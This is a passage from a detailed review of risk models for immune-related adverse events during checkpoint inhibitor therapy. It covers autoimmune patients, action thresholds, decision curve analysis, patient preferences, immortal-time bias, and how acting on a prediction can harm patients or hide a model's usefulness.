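About three in ten patients had a flare of their pre-existing disease. Other estimates are similar, at 20–30% for lung cancer (*Therapy with Immune Checkpoint Inhibitors for Solid Tumors*) and 36% in a review of 95 studies (summarised in the case report *Long-term complete radiological response to immunotherapy in a patient with metastatic NSCLC*). Most flares were mild or moderate, and they often came within two months of the first dose, according to *Safety and effectiveness of immune checkpoint inhibitors*. A clinic could therefore concentrate its phone calls in those two months.

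These patients' cancers responded about as well as other people's. Le and colleagues found a hazard ratio for death of 0.97, with an interval of 0.88 to 1.08, so a large loss of survival is unlikely. If doctors had refused to treat everyone in this group, about a third would have missed a substantial response to avoid a risk of severe irAEs that was hardly higher than average.

These figures describe only the patients whom doctors chose to treat. Doctors probably selected people with milder or well-controlled disease, watched them more closely and avoided ipilimumab when they could. The ratio of 1.08 for severe irAEs therefore reflects the risk after those precautions, not the risk from the disease itself. In the 17 studies covered by *Safety and effectiveness of immune checkpoint inhibitors*, 31.7% of 883 patients had active disease during treatment. The most common conditions were psoriasis,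 rheumatoid arthritis, inflammatory bowel disease and thyroiditis, so the figures provide little evidence about rarer ones that affect the nerves or muscles.

Some of the data also look incomplete. The review of 95 studies reports that irAEs killed 0.07% of patients, several times fewer than the 0.3–1.3% estimated for patients in general. Many of the studies probably missed or did not report deaths, since people with autoimmune disease are unlikely to be safer than everyone else, especially when 32% of them went to hospital.

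Some studies found a larger increase in risk. In *Pre-existing autoimmune disease as a risk factor for immune-related adverse events*, a study of 478 patients at one hospital, the odds of an irAE were 2.5 times as high in people with autoimmune disease, and the odds of stopping treatment because of one were 3.3 times as high. Only 28 patients had an autoimmune disease, so the 2.5 figure could be anywhere from 1.1 to 5.9. An odds ratio also exaggerates the difference in risk when the event is common. If 30% of patients without autoimmune disease have an irAE, odds 2.5 times as high mean a risk of about 52%, which is 1.7 times as high.

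Many of these patients already take drugs that suppress the immune system, and the evidence on whether these drugs weaken the cancer treatment is mixed. *Immune-Mediated Colitis Induced by Immune Checkpoint Inhibitors*, a 2026 review, finds no significant effect on outcomes. *Immunotherapy for Melanoma in Patients with Altered Immune Systems* describes the question as under debate. The studies used past records, so people on stronger drugs may have differed in other ways, such as having worse autoimmune disease. A few doctors have also added a preventive drug. *Beyond Tumor Immunity* mentions two patients with autoimmune disease who received tocilizumab before any flare. Their disease did not worsen, but two cases are far too few to guide the treatment of other patients.

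### When a prediction is enough to act on

Some actions are reasonable if the prediction is accurate, even without a trial showing that they help. For example, a clinic with one specialist nurse can reasonably phone the patients at highest risk first. It can also use predicted risk to prioritize patients for baseline tests, education and referral. If the calls don't help, the clinic loses some staff time, but the patients still receive their full cancer treatment.

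Changing the regimen, suppressing the immune system preventively and withholding the drug all need more justification than a high predicted risk, because each can weaken control of the cancer or cause other harm. A model estimates who will have a severe irAE, not who would avoid one if treated differently. Suppose two patients both have a 60% risk on ipilimumab and nivolumab. The first is prone to colitis, which ipilimumab causes more often than nivolumab does. The second has scarred lungs, which nivolumab alone might inflame. Dropping ipilimumab could help the first patient a great deal and the second hardly at all, although both would lose whatever benefit ipilimumab adds against the cancer.

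Trials report average effects, and applying them to high-risk patients requires an assumption. In CheckMate 511, the flipped dose reduced severe events by about 30% in relative terms. If the reduction is the same for everyone, then

events avoided = risk on the standard dose × 0.30

If an intervention cut every patient's risk by 30% in relative terms, a patient at 70% risk would gain 21 percentage points and a patient at 20% risk would gain six. A model would then be useful because it finds the patients with the most to gain. But nobody has checked whether the 30% holds for both high-risk and low-risk patients. The harm to survival might also vary with risk, particularly if the patients prone to irAEs are also those whose immune systems attack the tumour best.

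Researchers could test much of this without a new trial. They could run a finished model on the pre-treatment records of patients in CheckMate 067 and CheckMate 511, group the patients by predicted risk, and compare the regimens within each group. The comparison would be fair because the trials assigned patients to regimens at random. Researchers would have to pool several trials, though. If they split only the 360 patients of CheckMate 511 into a high-risk half and a low-risk half, the difference in benefit between the halves would be uncertain by about 20 percentage points in either direction.

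No large randomised trial of preventive drugs exists to reanalyse, but a model could make a new one smaller. To confirm that tocilizumab lowers the rate of severe irAEs from 34% to 22%, researchers would need about 430 patients for the usual 80% chance of detecting the effect. If they enrolled only patients at 60% risk, and the drug reduced risk by the same proportion, about 170 would be enough. Such a trial would also test the drug in the high-risk patients who would receive it in practice, and spare low-risk patients a drug they probably don't need. The trial would still be too small to detect a modest loss of cancer control, so the researchers would have to follow the patients for years and combine their results with those of other trials.

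## Setting the level of risk at which to act, and deciding with the patient

The action threshold is the predicted risk above which an action does more good than harm. A 12% risk of a severe irAE may be enough to justify a weekly phone call but far too low to justify a weaker cancer treatment. A clinic should work out the threshold for each action before it uses a model, and for some actions the threshold depends on the patient.

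### Working out a threshold

Suppose a patient's risk of the event is p. If the patient is going to have the event, acting brings a benefit B. If not, acting only does harm H, such as lost time, worry or a less effective treatment. Acting is worthwhile on average when

p × B > (1 − p) × H

Rearranging gives

p ÷ (1 − p) > H ÷ B

A doctor should act when the odds of the event exceed the harm of acting needlessly divided by the benefit of acting when needed. If the benefit is 19 times the harm, the odds must exceed 1 to 19, which is a risk of 5%.

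The rule can also be used in reverse, to work out how a patient weighs the two harms from the risk at which he would act. *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* describes a man who would have a biopsy if his risk of prostate cancer were 20% or more, but not below that. The odds at 20% are 1 to 4, so he regards a missed cancer as four times as harmful as an unnecessary biopsy.

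For a treatment, the benefit depends on how much of the risk it removes. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, imagine a drug that lowers the risk of a heart attack by 10% in relative terms and gives 1% of patients a serious side effect. If the two are equally harmful, the threshold is 10%, because a tenth of 10% is 1%. If the drug lowered the risk by 20%, the threshold would be 5%. In general:

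threshold = harm to each treated patient ÷ (share of the risk removed × harm of the event)

The table applies this reasoning to four actions against severe irAEs. The first two rows use invented figures. The last two use results from the CheckMate 067 melanoma trial and assume that a patient considers death within ten years five times as bad as a severe irAE.

| Action | Assumptions | Threshold |
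|---|---|---|
| Weekly phone calls for 12 weeks | Two nurse hours per patient; the clinic will spend up to 40 hours for each patient called who has the event | 5% |
| Preventive drug | Removes 30% of the risk; causes a serious infection, as bad as the event, in 3% of patients | 10% |
| Nivolumab alone instead of nivolumab with ipilimumab | Removes 64% of the risk; six fewer in 100 alive at ten years | 47% |
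| No checkpoint inhibitor instead of nivolumab | Removes all the risk; at least 18 fewer in 100 alive at ten years | 90% or more |

For a patient who regards death as ten times as bad as a severe irAE, the threshold for dropping ipilimumab rises to 93%. The threshold for withholding nivolumab is above 100%, so no predicted risk would justify withholding it. The threshold is lower after surgery, because surgery may already have cured the patient.

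A threshold is only as reliable as the evidence on how well the action works. The 5% threshold for phone calls holds only if finding an irAE early helps the patient. If it doesn't, no level of risk would justify the calls. For preventive drugs, nobody knows what share of the risk they remove, so nobody can yet calculate a real threshold.

### Net benefit and decision curves

Once a clinic has a threshold, it can ask whether using the model would do more good than simpler policies. Vickers and Elkin (2006), in *Decision curve analysis*, proposed a measure called net benefit for this purpose. It counts the true alarms and subtracts the false ones, after reducing the false ones to their proper weight:

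net benefit = true alarms ÷ n − (false alarms ÷ n) × t ÷ (1 − t)

Here n is the number of patients and t is the threshold. At a threshold of 5%, each false alarm counts as one nineteenth of a true alarm, and at 50% the two count equally.

CIPHER, the CT model for pneumonitis, had a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 83.3%. Among 1,000 patients with 50 cases, it would raise 40 true alarms and 158 false ones. At a threshold of 5%, the net benefit is 0.040 − 0.158 × (0.05 ÷ 0.95), or 0.032, which is the same as finding 32 cases per 1,000 patients with no false alarms.

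A model must also have a higher net benefit than both acting on every patient and acting on none. Acting on none always has a net benefit of zero.

| Threshold | False alarms worth one true alarm | Use the model | Act on everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 0.038 | 0.040 |
| 5% | 19 | 0.032 | 0.000 |
| 10% | 9 | 0.022 | −0.056 |
| 20% | 4 | 0.000 | −0.188 |
| 25% | 3 | −0.013 | −0.267 |

If the threshold for an extra blood test is 5%, the model is clearly the best of the three policies. Testing everyone would be as good as testing no one, because the harm of the 950 needless tests would exactly offset the benefit of the 50 useful ones. For a clinic that already tests everyone, switching to the model would be as good as sparing about 600 patients in 1,000 a needless test without missing any cases.

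Flagged patients have an average risk of 20%, so dropping a drug for them makes sense only if the threshold for doing so is below 20%. With a threshold of 25% or more, acting on the flags does more harm than leaving everyone's treatment unchanged. The same model can therefore justify a blood test but not a change of drug. If an action is so harmless that its threshold is below about 1.2%, the clinic should skip the model and act on everyone, because the 10 cases the model misses matter more than the 792 needless actions it avoids.

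The table treats the model as a single yes-or-no flag. In a full analysis, the team raises the cut-off along with the threshold, flags only patients whose predicted risk is above it, and plots the net benefit at each point as a decision curve. A stricter cut-off might pick out a few patients at 40% risk for whom a bigger change is worth considering, provided the model can identify them.

The example is also uncertain. If CIPHER's true sensitivity were 56%, the low end of its plausible range, its net benefit at a 5% threshold would be 0.020, which is still better than either simple policy.

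Net benefit leaves out the cost of running the model. That hardly matters for CIPHER, which uses a scan most patients already have, but it matters for a model that needs a special blood panel. Vickers and colleagues suggest asking how many patients the clinic would be willing to test to find one case if the test were perfect. If the answer is 100, the clinic would subtract 1 ÷ 100 from the net benefit, reducing a net benefit of 0.032 to 0.022.

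### How wrong risks lead to wrong actions

Miscalibration does harm when it moves a patient's predicted risk across the threshold. Vickers and colleagues give the example of a man whose risk of prostate cancer is 40%. A miscalibrated model puts it at 4%, so he turns down a biopsy he should have had.

The heart models of Sayer and colleagues already have the opposite error, with predicted risks at least twelve times too high. If a clinic trusted the elastic net's predictions and acted on every risk of 50% or more, the net benefit would be (218 − 5,193) ÷ 18,335, or −0.27. That is as bad as needlessly changing treatment for 27 in every 100 patients and helping nobody.

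The same flag could still be useful for a mild action. At a threshold of 2%, its net benefit is 0.006, compared with about zero for acting on everyone or on no one. The gain is small because only 20 patients in 1,000 have the event. For a side effect this rare, even a good model usually supports only actions with low thresholds. In the elastic net's highest-risk tier, 9.2% of patients had an event, so no action with a threshold above about 9% could be justified for that tier as a whole.

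A higher AUC isn't enough to decide which model to use, either. *Decision curve analysis: confidence intervals and hypothesis testing for net benefit* describes a comparison of two models for predicting prostate cancer in men with a raised level of PSA, a blood marker. The model with the higher AUC (0.67 against 0.61) was somewhat miscalibrated. Vickers and colleagues report that, in the same research, one model had a lower net benefit than biopsying every man because it underestimated the risk.

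Small errors in predicted risk matter most close to the threshold. *Causal AI for cancer immunotherapy* argues that many immunotherapy decisions are this close, such as whether to avoid chest radiotherapy because of the risk of pneumonitis, and calls for researchers to set action thresholds in advance. Because individual predictions are also unstable, which side of the threshold some patients fall on will depend partly on chance.

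### Decision curves in irAE papers

Decision curves have become common in medical papers, but many researchers draw them without deciding what the model is for. Capogrosso and Vickers (2019), in *A systematic review of the literature demonstrates some errors*, examined 50 papers from across medicine and found that 54% did not use an appropriate range of thresholds. However, 92% interpreted their curves correctly and 81% clearly reported the decision at issue.

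Papers on irAEs show the same weakness. *Risk Factors and Prediction Model for Early‐Onset Immune‐Related Adverse Events*, the study of 680 patients at one hospital, reports a net benefit at thresholds from 15% to 85%. The team proposes the model for screening and monitoring, but a doctor who waited for a risk of 85% before monitoring a patient would be treating one needless round of monitoring as nearly six times as bad as missing an irAE, a view that few doctors, if any, are likely to hold. The low thresholds that suit monitoring fall outside the range where the team found a benefit.

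The thresholds are even harder to interpret because the outcome includes any irAE within three months. The most common was subclinical hypothyroidism, a mild thyroid abnormality found by blood test. Missing a case of it is much less serious than missing severe colitis, so a single threshold can't suit both. The team also drew the curve from the same patients it used to build the model, which tends to make a model look better than it is.

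Cao and colleagues report that their lung cancer model beat both simple policies "across a large range of thresholds", but they don't state the range or what action would be taken. Their published results allow a rough check. In the later group of 130 patients, 82 had an irAE of some grade. The model flagged 73 of those and 16 of the other 48. Compared with monitoring all 130, monitoring only the flagged patients would spare 32 people unnecessary monitoring but miss nine who had an irAE. The model is therefore better than monitoring everyone only if the threshold is above about 22%. A clinic that wanted to monitor anyone with a risk above 10% would do better to monitor everyone than to use this cut-off, although the model might be the better choice with a lower cut-off.

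Xu and colleagues refer to "clinically relevant threshold probabilities" without saying what they are, and show the irAE curves only for the patients used to build the model. In the heart-toxicity review, *Prediction models for immune checkpoint inhibitor-related cardiovascular toxicity*, only 15 of the 84 models had a decision curve or a similar analysis. The reviewers mostly summarise the results as broad net benefits, which doesn't help a clinic considering one particular action.

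Another mistake is to choose the threshold from the decision curve. *Seven Common Errors in Decision Curve Analysis* (2023) gives the example of a cancer model that looks useful only at thresholds between 25% and 50%. Doctors usually offer a biopsy at a risk of about 10%, where the model does worse than a biopsy for everyone, so they should not use it. Some researchers would instead recommend using it at thresholds of 25% to 50%. Researchers should name the action and agree a reasonable range of thresholds before they look at the curve.

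### What patients are willing to accept

A clinic can set one risk threshold for all patients when the action is a phone call. Vickers and colleagues advise that the clinic doesn't need to find out each patient's own threshold if a model has the highest net benefit across the whole range of reasonable thresholds. Changing cancer treatment is different, because reasonable people disagree widely about how much risk they would accept to live longer.

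Oliveri, Lanzoni and colleagues (2023), in *Balancing benefits and risks in lung cancer therapies*, asked 307 people with lung cancer in Italy and Belgium to choose repeatedly between two imaginary treatments. The treatments differed in the chances of five-year survival, lasting skin problems and extreme tiredness, in hair loss, and in whether the patient took a pill or had an infusion. On average, patients would accept 8.6 percentage points more risk of lasting skin problems, or 6.1 points more risk of extreme tiredness, for a one-point higher chance of surviving five years.

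Those averages include the two thirds of Italian patients and 57% of Belgian patients who chose the option with the best survival every time, whatever the side effects. Some may have truly preferred this, while others may have been simplifying a tiring task. Without these patients, the averages fell to 2.7 points for skin problems and 3.1 for tiredness. Patients over 65 and those with less education tended to give side effects more weight.

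If patients weighed a severe irAE against death as the survey's patients weighed lasting skin problems, the threshold for dropping ipilimumab would be about 80% using the figure for everyone and about 25% using the figure for those willing to trade. The comparison is rough, since severe colitis is much worse than a rash, and giving the side effect more weight would lower both thresholds.

People with melanoma gave more cautious answers in *Preferences of German and Swiss melanoma patients for toxicities versus melanoma recurrence* (Kähler, Hüning and colleagues, 2023). The participants had low-risk melanoma and did not need further treatment. They imagined having a more dangerous melanoma, which would return within five years in 70 of 100 untreated patients, and stated how many of those relapses a drug would have to prevent before they would take it.

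| Checkpoint inhibitor treatment | Relapses to prevent, out of 70 (median) |
|---|---|
| PD-1 drug, no side effects | 10 |
| PD-1 drug, mild to moderate side effects | 20 |
| PD-1 drug, severe side effects | 50 |
| PD-1 and CTLA-4 drugs, severe side effects | 50 |

Kähler and colleagues point out that the drugs prevent fewer relapses than participants wanted in return for severe side effects. Yet the same participants rated a relapse as worse than severe side effects, with a median acceptability of 10 out of 100 for relapse and 31 to 34 for severe side effects. Individual answers ranged from 0 to 70, so the medians are a poor guide to any one person's view. None of the participants was actually facing the decision, and people who are may answer differently.

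Preferences also vary with the disease. *Patient Preferences for Unresectable Hepatocellular Carcinoma Treatments* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 200 people with advanced liver cancer, who valued ten more months of normal daily function at least as highly as ten more months of life. The team included staff from Genentech, which sells a checkpoint inhibitor for this cancer. By contrast, *Incorporating risk preferences of patients in the valuation of immune checkpoint inhibitors* suggests that some people with lung cancer may accept extra risk near the end of life for a chance of living longer. A doctor can't safely guess a patient's preference from the diagnosis.

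### Explaining a predicted risk

Counts are easier to picture than percentages, and they work best when they all use the same total. "Twice the risk" could mean an increase from 1 person in 100 to 2, or from 30 to 60. In their survey, Oliveri and colleagues gave each chance both as a percentage and as a number out of 100, with a drawing. For survival, they also stated how many people would die, so that the wording didn't emphasise only the chance of surviving.

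Patients should hear the expected benefit along with the risk, in the same units and over a stated time. A patient who hears only that 70 in 100 people have a severe side effect may refuse a drug that offers the best chance of survival. The benefit also needs to be described clearly. Oliveri and colleagues suspect that some patients took "surviving 5 years" to mean five years without symptoms, which would have made survival look more attractive than it was.

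Many patients will need time and a second explanation. About three in ten people in the lung cancer survey had signs of limited health literacy, meaning trouble understanding and using medical information. In the melanoma study, the team excluded 11 to 25 of 162 people from each analysis, mainly because the order of their answers suggested they had misunderstood the task. After explaining the figures, a doctor can ask the patient to repeat them in their own words.

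Doctors should also tell patients how uncertain the prediction is. The estimated risk could be wrong, and even if it is correct, doctors can't know from it which patients will become ill.

Finally, the doctor needs to know whether the patient is more worried about the cancer or about the side effects of immunotherapy. Vickers and colleagues describe a similar scale for biopsy, which runs from worry about the disease to worry about the biopsy. The patient's answer gives the doctor a rough idea of their threshold without any mention of odds.

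Here is how a doctor might put all this to someone with advanced melanoma whose predicted risk on two drugs is 70%:

> "If 100 people like you took both drugs, we would expect about 70 to have a serious side effect, often one that needs hospital care. If they took only one drug, we would expect about 25. Most people recover, but some are left with a lasting problem such as diabetes, and a few die. The second drug may help you live longer. In a large study, 43 out of 100 people who took both drugs were alive ten years later, and 57 had died. With one drug, 37 were alive and 63 had died. The 70 comes from a computer program that learned from past patients. The true number could be nearer 55 or 85, and nobody can tell you whether you will be one of the people who gets ill. Some people want the best chance of a long life, whatever the side effects, and others are more afraid of a problem that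 never goes away. Which matters more to you?"

The survival figures come from CheckMate 067. The 70 and its range are invented. The 25 is based on the unchecked assumption that dropping ipilimumab lowers this patient's risk by the same proportion as it did in the trial.

For every 100 patients with a predicted risk of 70%, the second drug means about 45 more severe side effects and about six more people alive at ten years. The harm and benefit balance for someone who regards death within ten years as 7.5 times as bad as a severe side effect. At the trial's average risk of 59%, that ratio is 6.3. Learning that the risk is 70% instead of 59% should therefore change the choice only for people who put the ratio between 6.3 and 7.5. At a predicted risk of 30%, the ratio would be 3.2, which could change more people's minds. The uncertainty about survival matters just as much, because if the second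 drug kept 14 more people in 100 alive instead of six, the ratio would be 3.2 even for patients at 70% risk.

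## How acting on a prediction can harm patients

An irAE is a sign that the drug has activated the immune system, which is also how the drug attacks the tumour. Patients who have irAEs often live longer than those who have none. A model that identifies patients at high risk of an irAE may therefore also identify those whom the drug helps most, and giving them a weaker treatment could harm them more than the irAEs it would prevent.

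The thresholds in the previous section assumed that every patient gains the same amount from a second drug. For someone who considers death within ten years five times as bad as a severe irAE, the threshold for dropping ipilimumab was 47%, because dropping it would leave six fewer patients in 100 alive at ten years. If dropping it would leave 12 fewer in 100 alive among flagged patients, the threshold would be 94%, and almost none of them should drop the drug.

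### How strong the link appears

*Immune checkpoint inhibitor therapy in advanced cancer* (Qian, Ma and colleagues, 2025) pooled 38 studies with 55,966 patients and found a hazard ratio for death of 0.58 (95% interval 0.49 to 0.69), so patients with an irAE died at a 42% lower rate than those without one. *Prognostic relevance of immune-related adverse events in lung cancer patients* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) found a ratio of 0.57 in 41,050 people with lung cancer. *Cutaneous adverse events associated with the efficacy and benefit of immune checkpoint* (Zhang and Gao, 2025) found a ratio of 0.54 for skin irAEs in 26,817 people with various cancers.

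The three reviews probably share many of the same studies, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Journals are also more likely to publish striking results. When Zhang and Gao added estimates for 18 missing results, the ratio for skin irAEs rose from 0.54 to 0.74. The remaining problem, timing, can create a link where none exists.

### Immortal-time bias

A patient has to live long enough to develop an irAE, so someone who dies of cancer in the third week usually counts as a patient without one. This distorts survival comparisons between patients with and without irAEs. Statisticians call the error immortal-time bias, because patients in the irAE group could not have died before their irAE began.

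Suppose 100 patients start a drug, and irAEs are unrelated to survival. Forty patients die of cancer in the first three months, before any irAE has appeared. At three months, 30 of the 60 survivors have an irAE. By the end of the year, ten of those 30 have died, and so have ten of the 30 who had no irAE at three months.

| | irAE | No irAE |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who started the drug | 30 | 70 |
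| Alive at three months | 30 | 30 |
| Alive at one year | 20 | 20 |
| One-year survival, counted from the first dose | 67% | 29% |
| Survival to one year, counted from three months | 67% | 67% |

When survival is counted from the first dose, patients with an irAE seem more than twice as likely to survive the year. The whole difference comes from the 40 early deaths, which are all counted in the "no irAE" column.

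The last row of the table is a landmark analysis. Researchers choose a date, leave out everyone who died before it, and group the others by whether they had an irAE by then. Another method, the time-dependent Cox model, counts each patient as free of irAEs until their first irAE starts, and as having had one from then on. It uses data from every patient, including those who die early.

A landmark analysis also has weaknesses, because it drops patients who died of an early irAE and counts anyone whose irAE began after the landmark date as having none. *Cutaneous immune-related adverse events independently predict overall survival* set that date at 2.2 months, the median time at which skin irAEs began. About half of the patients with a skin irAE developed it later, so the analysis put them in the comparison group. This would make a real link between skin irAEs and survival look weaker.

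An analysis labelled "landmark" can still be biased. In *Development of immune-related adverse events is associated with improved survival outcomes*, the main analysis included only patients alive at three months but grouped them by whether they had an irAE at any time afterwards. Only patients who lived to month eight could have an irAE then, so some of the bias could return. A further analysis counted only irAEs from the first three months.

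### What remains of the link

The correction changed the result much more in one 2026 study than in another. Kuwabara, Ohya and colleagues (2026), in *Association of Immune‐Related Adverse Events and the Efficacy of Immune Checkpoint Inhibitors*, followed 129 people with lung cancer. The hazard ratio for death was 0.42 without a correction and 0.93 with a time-dependent model, so the apparent benefit almost disappeared. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Immune-related adverse events and survival in advanced gastric and gastro-oesophageal junction adenocarcinoma*, studied 327 people with stomach cancer. Their uncorrected hazard ratio was also 0.42, but it was 0.43 with a time-dependent model and 0.52 in a landmark analysis at 12 weeks.

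The lung cancer study included only 46 deaths. By a standard formula, a study of that size would detect a true ratio of 0.60 only about four times in ten, so it cannot rule out a useful link. Pooled landmark results still support a link, with a ratio of 0.54 across six studies in *Association of Immune Related Adverse Events With Efficacy of Immune Checkpoint Inhibitors* (2021) and 0.59 for skin irAEs in Zhang and Gao's review. The link is probably real in some cancers, though weaker than in the headline figures.

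The link between irAEs and better outcomes seems least reliable in lung cancer. Zhu and colleagues' PET/CT study found a ratio of 1.00 at three months, with an interval of 0.64 to 1.57. *Association of endocrine immune-related adverse events with progression-free survival* reports ratios near 1 for progression of lung cancer in patients with hormone-gland irAEs. *Safety of immune checkpoint inhibitors for cancer treatment* (2025) reports that patients in Qatar with irAEs died faster than those without, with a ratio of 1.86.

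The table compares hazard ratios by organ for the stomach cancer patients and for melanoma patients who took ipilimumab and nivolumab. The melanoma figures come from *Immune-related hepatitis and hypophysitis are associated with superior survival in melanoma patients*. Both sets of ratios are from time-dependent models.

| Organ | Stomach cancer | Melanoma, two drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Skin | 0.30 (0.18–0.49) | 0.32 (0.10–1.05) |
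| Hormone glands | 0.35 (0.18–0.67) | Pituitary 0.22 (0.05–0.90); thyroid, no clear link |
| Liver | 0.66 (0.31–1.37) | 0.54 (0.29–0.99) |
| Bowel | 0.71 (0.36–1.38) | No clear link |
| Joints and muscles | 0.89 (0.46–1.70) | 0.39 (0.15–1.01) |
| Lung | 1.13 (0.52–2.46) | No clear link |

Skin irAEs are associated with longer survival in both groups, but lung irAEs are not associated with it in either. Most of the other intervals are wide enough to include both a strong link and no link.

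The clearest evidence of harm concerns the lungs. In *Prognostic Impact of Checkpoint Inhibitor Pneumonitis*, Yamaguchi, Yano and colleagues (2026) followed 191 lung cancer patients at 15 Japanese hospitals and scanned everyone's chest at three and six months. After the first three months, patients who had already developed pneumonitis died at 2.22 times the rate of those who had not. For pneumonitis of grade 3 or worse, the ratio was 3.37, but the interval was wide (1.57 to 7.23) because there were only 11 such cases. When the team compared all patients over two years without accounting for when pneumonitis developed, it found no significant difference.

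Severe irAEs went with longer survival in some studies and shorter survival in others. In the studies pooled by Qian and colleagues, the ratio was 0.54 for mild or moderate irAEs and 0.70 for severe ones. Among 870 patients whom the team followed itself, the ratios were 0.51 and 1.93, so severe irAEs went with shorter survival. Among lung cancer patients on atezolizumab, the ratios were 0.45 and 1.04, in a comparison that did not correct for timing (*Association between Immune-Related Adverse Events and Atezolizumab in Previously Treated Patients*, 2024). In melanoma, severe irAEs went with longer survival even after a correction, with a ratio of 0.55 among 319 patients (*Association between Immune-Related Adverse Events and Survival*, 2021).

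Patients with severe immune-related adverse events often do worse than patients with mild ones. *Immunosuppression for immune-related adverse events during checkpoint inhibition* (2023) points out that deaths from the events themselves are too rare to explain this difference. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that lasting lung damage may rule out further cancer treatment, and that early high-dose steroids may make the immunotherapy less effective.

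### What the link means for a risk score

All of these studies compare patients who had an irAE with patients who did not. A clinic has only a predicted risk, which may relate to survival quite differently than an actual irAE does. For example, a model that relies on scarred lungs and poor general health could flag patients who will die sooner, while a melanoma model that detects a responsive immune system could flag those who will live longest.

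A team can check whether high-risk patients live longer by grouping past patients by their predicted risk on the first day and comparing survival between the groups. This avoids immortal-time bias because every patient has a score before treatment starts. If high-risk patients live longer, the clinic has a strong reason not to weaken their treatment. If they die sooner, that doesn't settle whether they should get a gentler regimen, because sicker patients may benefit from the stronger one as much as other patients do.

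### Models that predict benefit and harm together

One way to address this is to also predict whether the treatment will work. The lung cancer model in *AI-driven dual-task prediction model* uses CT scans, blood tests and clinical data from 333 patients at one hospital in Jiangsu. It predicts irAEs of grade 3 or worse with an AUC of 0.85 and the cancer's response to treatment with an AUC of 0.866. The team wants doctors to take particular care with patients who are unlikely to respond and likely to have a severe irAE.

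There are several reasons to doubt the figures:

- The team recorded a severe irAE in 56% of patients, although it cites a usual rate of about 10%. It lists nobody with a mild one, so it may have left those patients out or counted them as severe.
- It chose the best of 12 algorithms by their AUCs on the test patients, which makes the winner look too good.
- A model with clinical data alone did about as well on both outcomes together (0.847 against 0.866, a difference that chance could explain).
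- The paper lists 67 test patients, but the published accuracy, precision, sensitivity and F1 fit a test group of 100. Added to the 266 training patients, that makes more than 333, so either the listed split is wrong or some patients were in both groups.

The model correctly identified 47 of 56 patients with a severe irAE, but only 16 of the 35 whose cancer responded. A doctor who withheld the drug from everyone the model classed as a non-responder would have denied it to 19 of the 35 patients it helped.

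Even a perfect version of the model would not show how much the PD-1 drug adds, because it predicts how patients do on their whole treatment. Every patient in the study received a PD-1 drug, and nine in ten also received chemotherapy or a drug that blocks blood vessel growth. For example, one patient might have a 60% chance of surviving a year with the PD-1 drug and 55% without it, while another has 30% with it and 10% without it. A survival model would rank the first patient higher, although the second gains four times as much from the drug. The Vanderbilt models, which pair three irAEs with survival, have the same limitation.

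Joint models, which predict both toxicity and response, are still better than toxicity scores alone. A doctor who sees a high risk of colitis next to a good chance of response is less likely to see the colitis risk as a reason to stop treatment.

### Why a predicted risk is not the effect of an action

A model trained on past records learns what happened to patients under the care they received. Doctors chose that care partly because of the patients' risks, so a model can rate high-risk patients as low-risk because their doctors' caution protected them.

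In this invented example, doctors gave one drug to everyone with scarred lungs and two drugs to everyone else.

| | True risk on one drug | True risk on two drugs | Past treatment | Model's predicted risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scarred lungs | 15% | 50% | One drug | 15% |
| Healthy lungs | 10% | 30% | Two drugs | 30% |

The model is perfectly calibrated and would pass an external test at any hospital with the same treatment habits. But if a clinic offers two drugs to everyone with a predicted risk below 20%, it will offer them to the patients with scarred lungs, whose risk will rise to 50% if they take both.

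Adding the number of drugs as an input would not help. No patient with scarred lungs took two drugs, so the records contain no information about the 50%.

The remedy is to predict each patient's outcomes under each treatment the clinic might give, which statisticians call prediction under intervention. For a choice between one drug and two, the model would estimate the risk of a severe irAE and the chance of survival under each option. Randomised trials are the best source of data because the choice of treatment did not depend on the patient. A team using ordinary patient records has to adjust for the reasons behind doctors' choices, and some of those reasons are never recorded.

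### Predictions that confirm themselves

When doctors act on a model's predictions, they change the outcomes later used to judge it. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes an imaginary hospital that wants to give less radiotherapy to people near the end of life. The hospital builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour grows, and treats only the patients predicted to live longest. Patients with fast-growing tumours have the worst outlook, so they get no radiotherapy, even though their tumours respond to it best.

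Suppose there are 100 patients of each kind, and the hospital used to treat all of them.

| | Predicted survival | Survival before the model | Survival after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-growing tumours | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Slow-growing tumours | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| AUC of the model | | 0.65 | 0.75 |

Withholding the treatment leads to twenty more deaths within six months. It also widens the gap between the groups, so the model ranks patients better and its AUC improves. A hospital that tracked only the AUC would conclude that the model was working well.

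Van Amsterdam and colleagues ran simulations to see how often this could happen. At ordinary strengths of treatment effect, the AUC of harmful models stayed the same or rose, sometimes by more than 0.1. They also point to a real score with the same purpose, the Manchester score, which doctors use in small cell lung cancer to avoid overtreating people with a poor outlook.

A joint model for immunotherapy could go wrong in the same way. If doctors stop the drug early in patients with a poor predicted response, some of those cancers will grow because the treatment stopped, and the model will look correct in the records. Extra testing can also make a prediction look correct. If a clinic checks flagged patients' liver enzymes every week and everyone else's once a month, it will find more hepatitis among the flagged patients even if their true risk is the same.

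### Predictions that cancel themselves

A useful model can look as if it is failing. Suppose a model flags 100 of a clinic's 1,000 patients each year. The flagged patients have a 30% risk of a severe irAE, and the other 900 have a 5% risk. The clinic then finds an action that cuts the flagged patients' risk to 10%. Twenty fewer patients a year have a severe irAE, but the share of flagged patients who have one falls from 30% to 10%, and the AUC falls from 0.66 to 0.54. If the clinic then stopped using the model because of its poor accuracy, 20 more patients a year would have a severe irAE.

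A change in AUC can be good or bad, depending on what the model predicts and what the clinic did before. Van Amsterdam and colleagues worked out the combinations for a simple case in which patients differ in one yes-or-no feature and the clinic previously treated either everyone or no one.

| The model predicts | The clinic now treats | Treated before | AUC rises | AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
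| A bad outcome, such as a severe irAE | High-risk patients | No one | Harm | Benefit |
| A bad outcome | High-risk patients | Everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| A good outcome, such as survival | Patients likely to do well | No one | Benefit | Harm |
| A good outcome | Patients likely to do well | Everyone | Harm | Benefit |

In real clinics, treatment already varies before a model arrives, the mix of patients changes, and the AUC moves by chance, so the table should not be used as a test. But it does show that we cannot judge from the AUC alone whether patients are better off.

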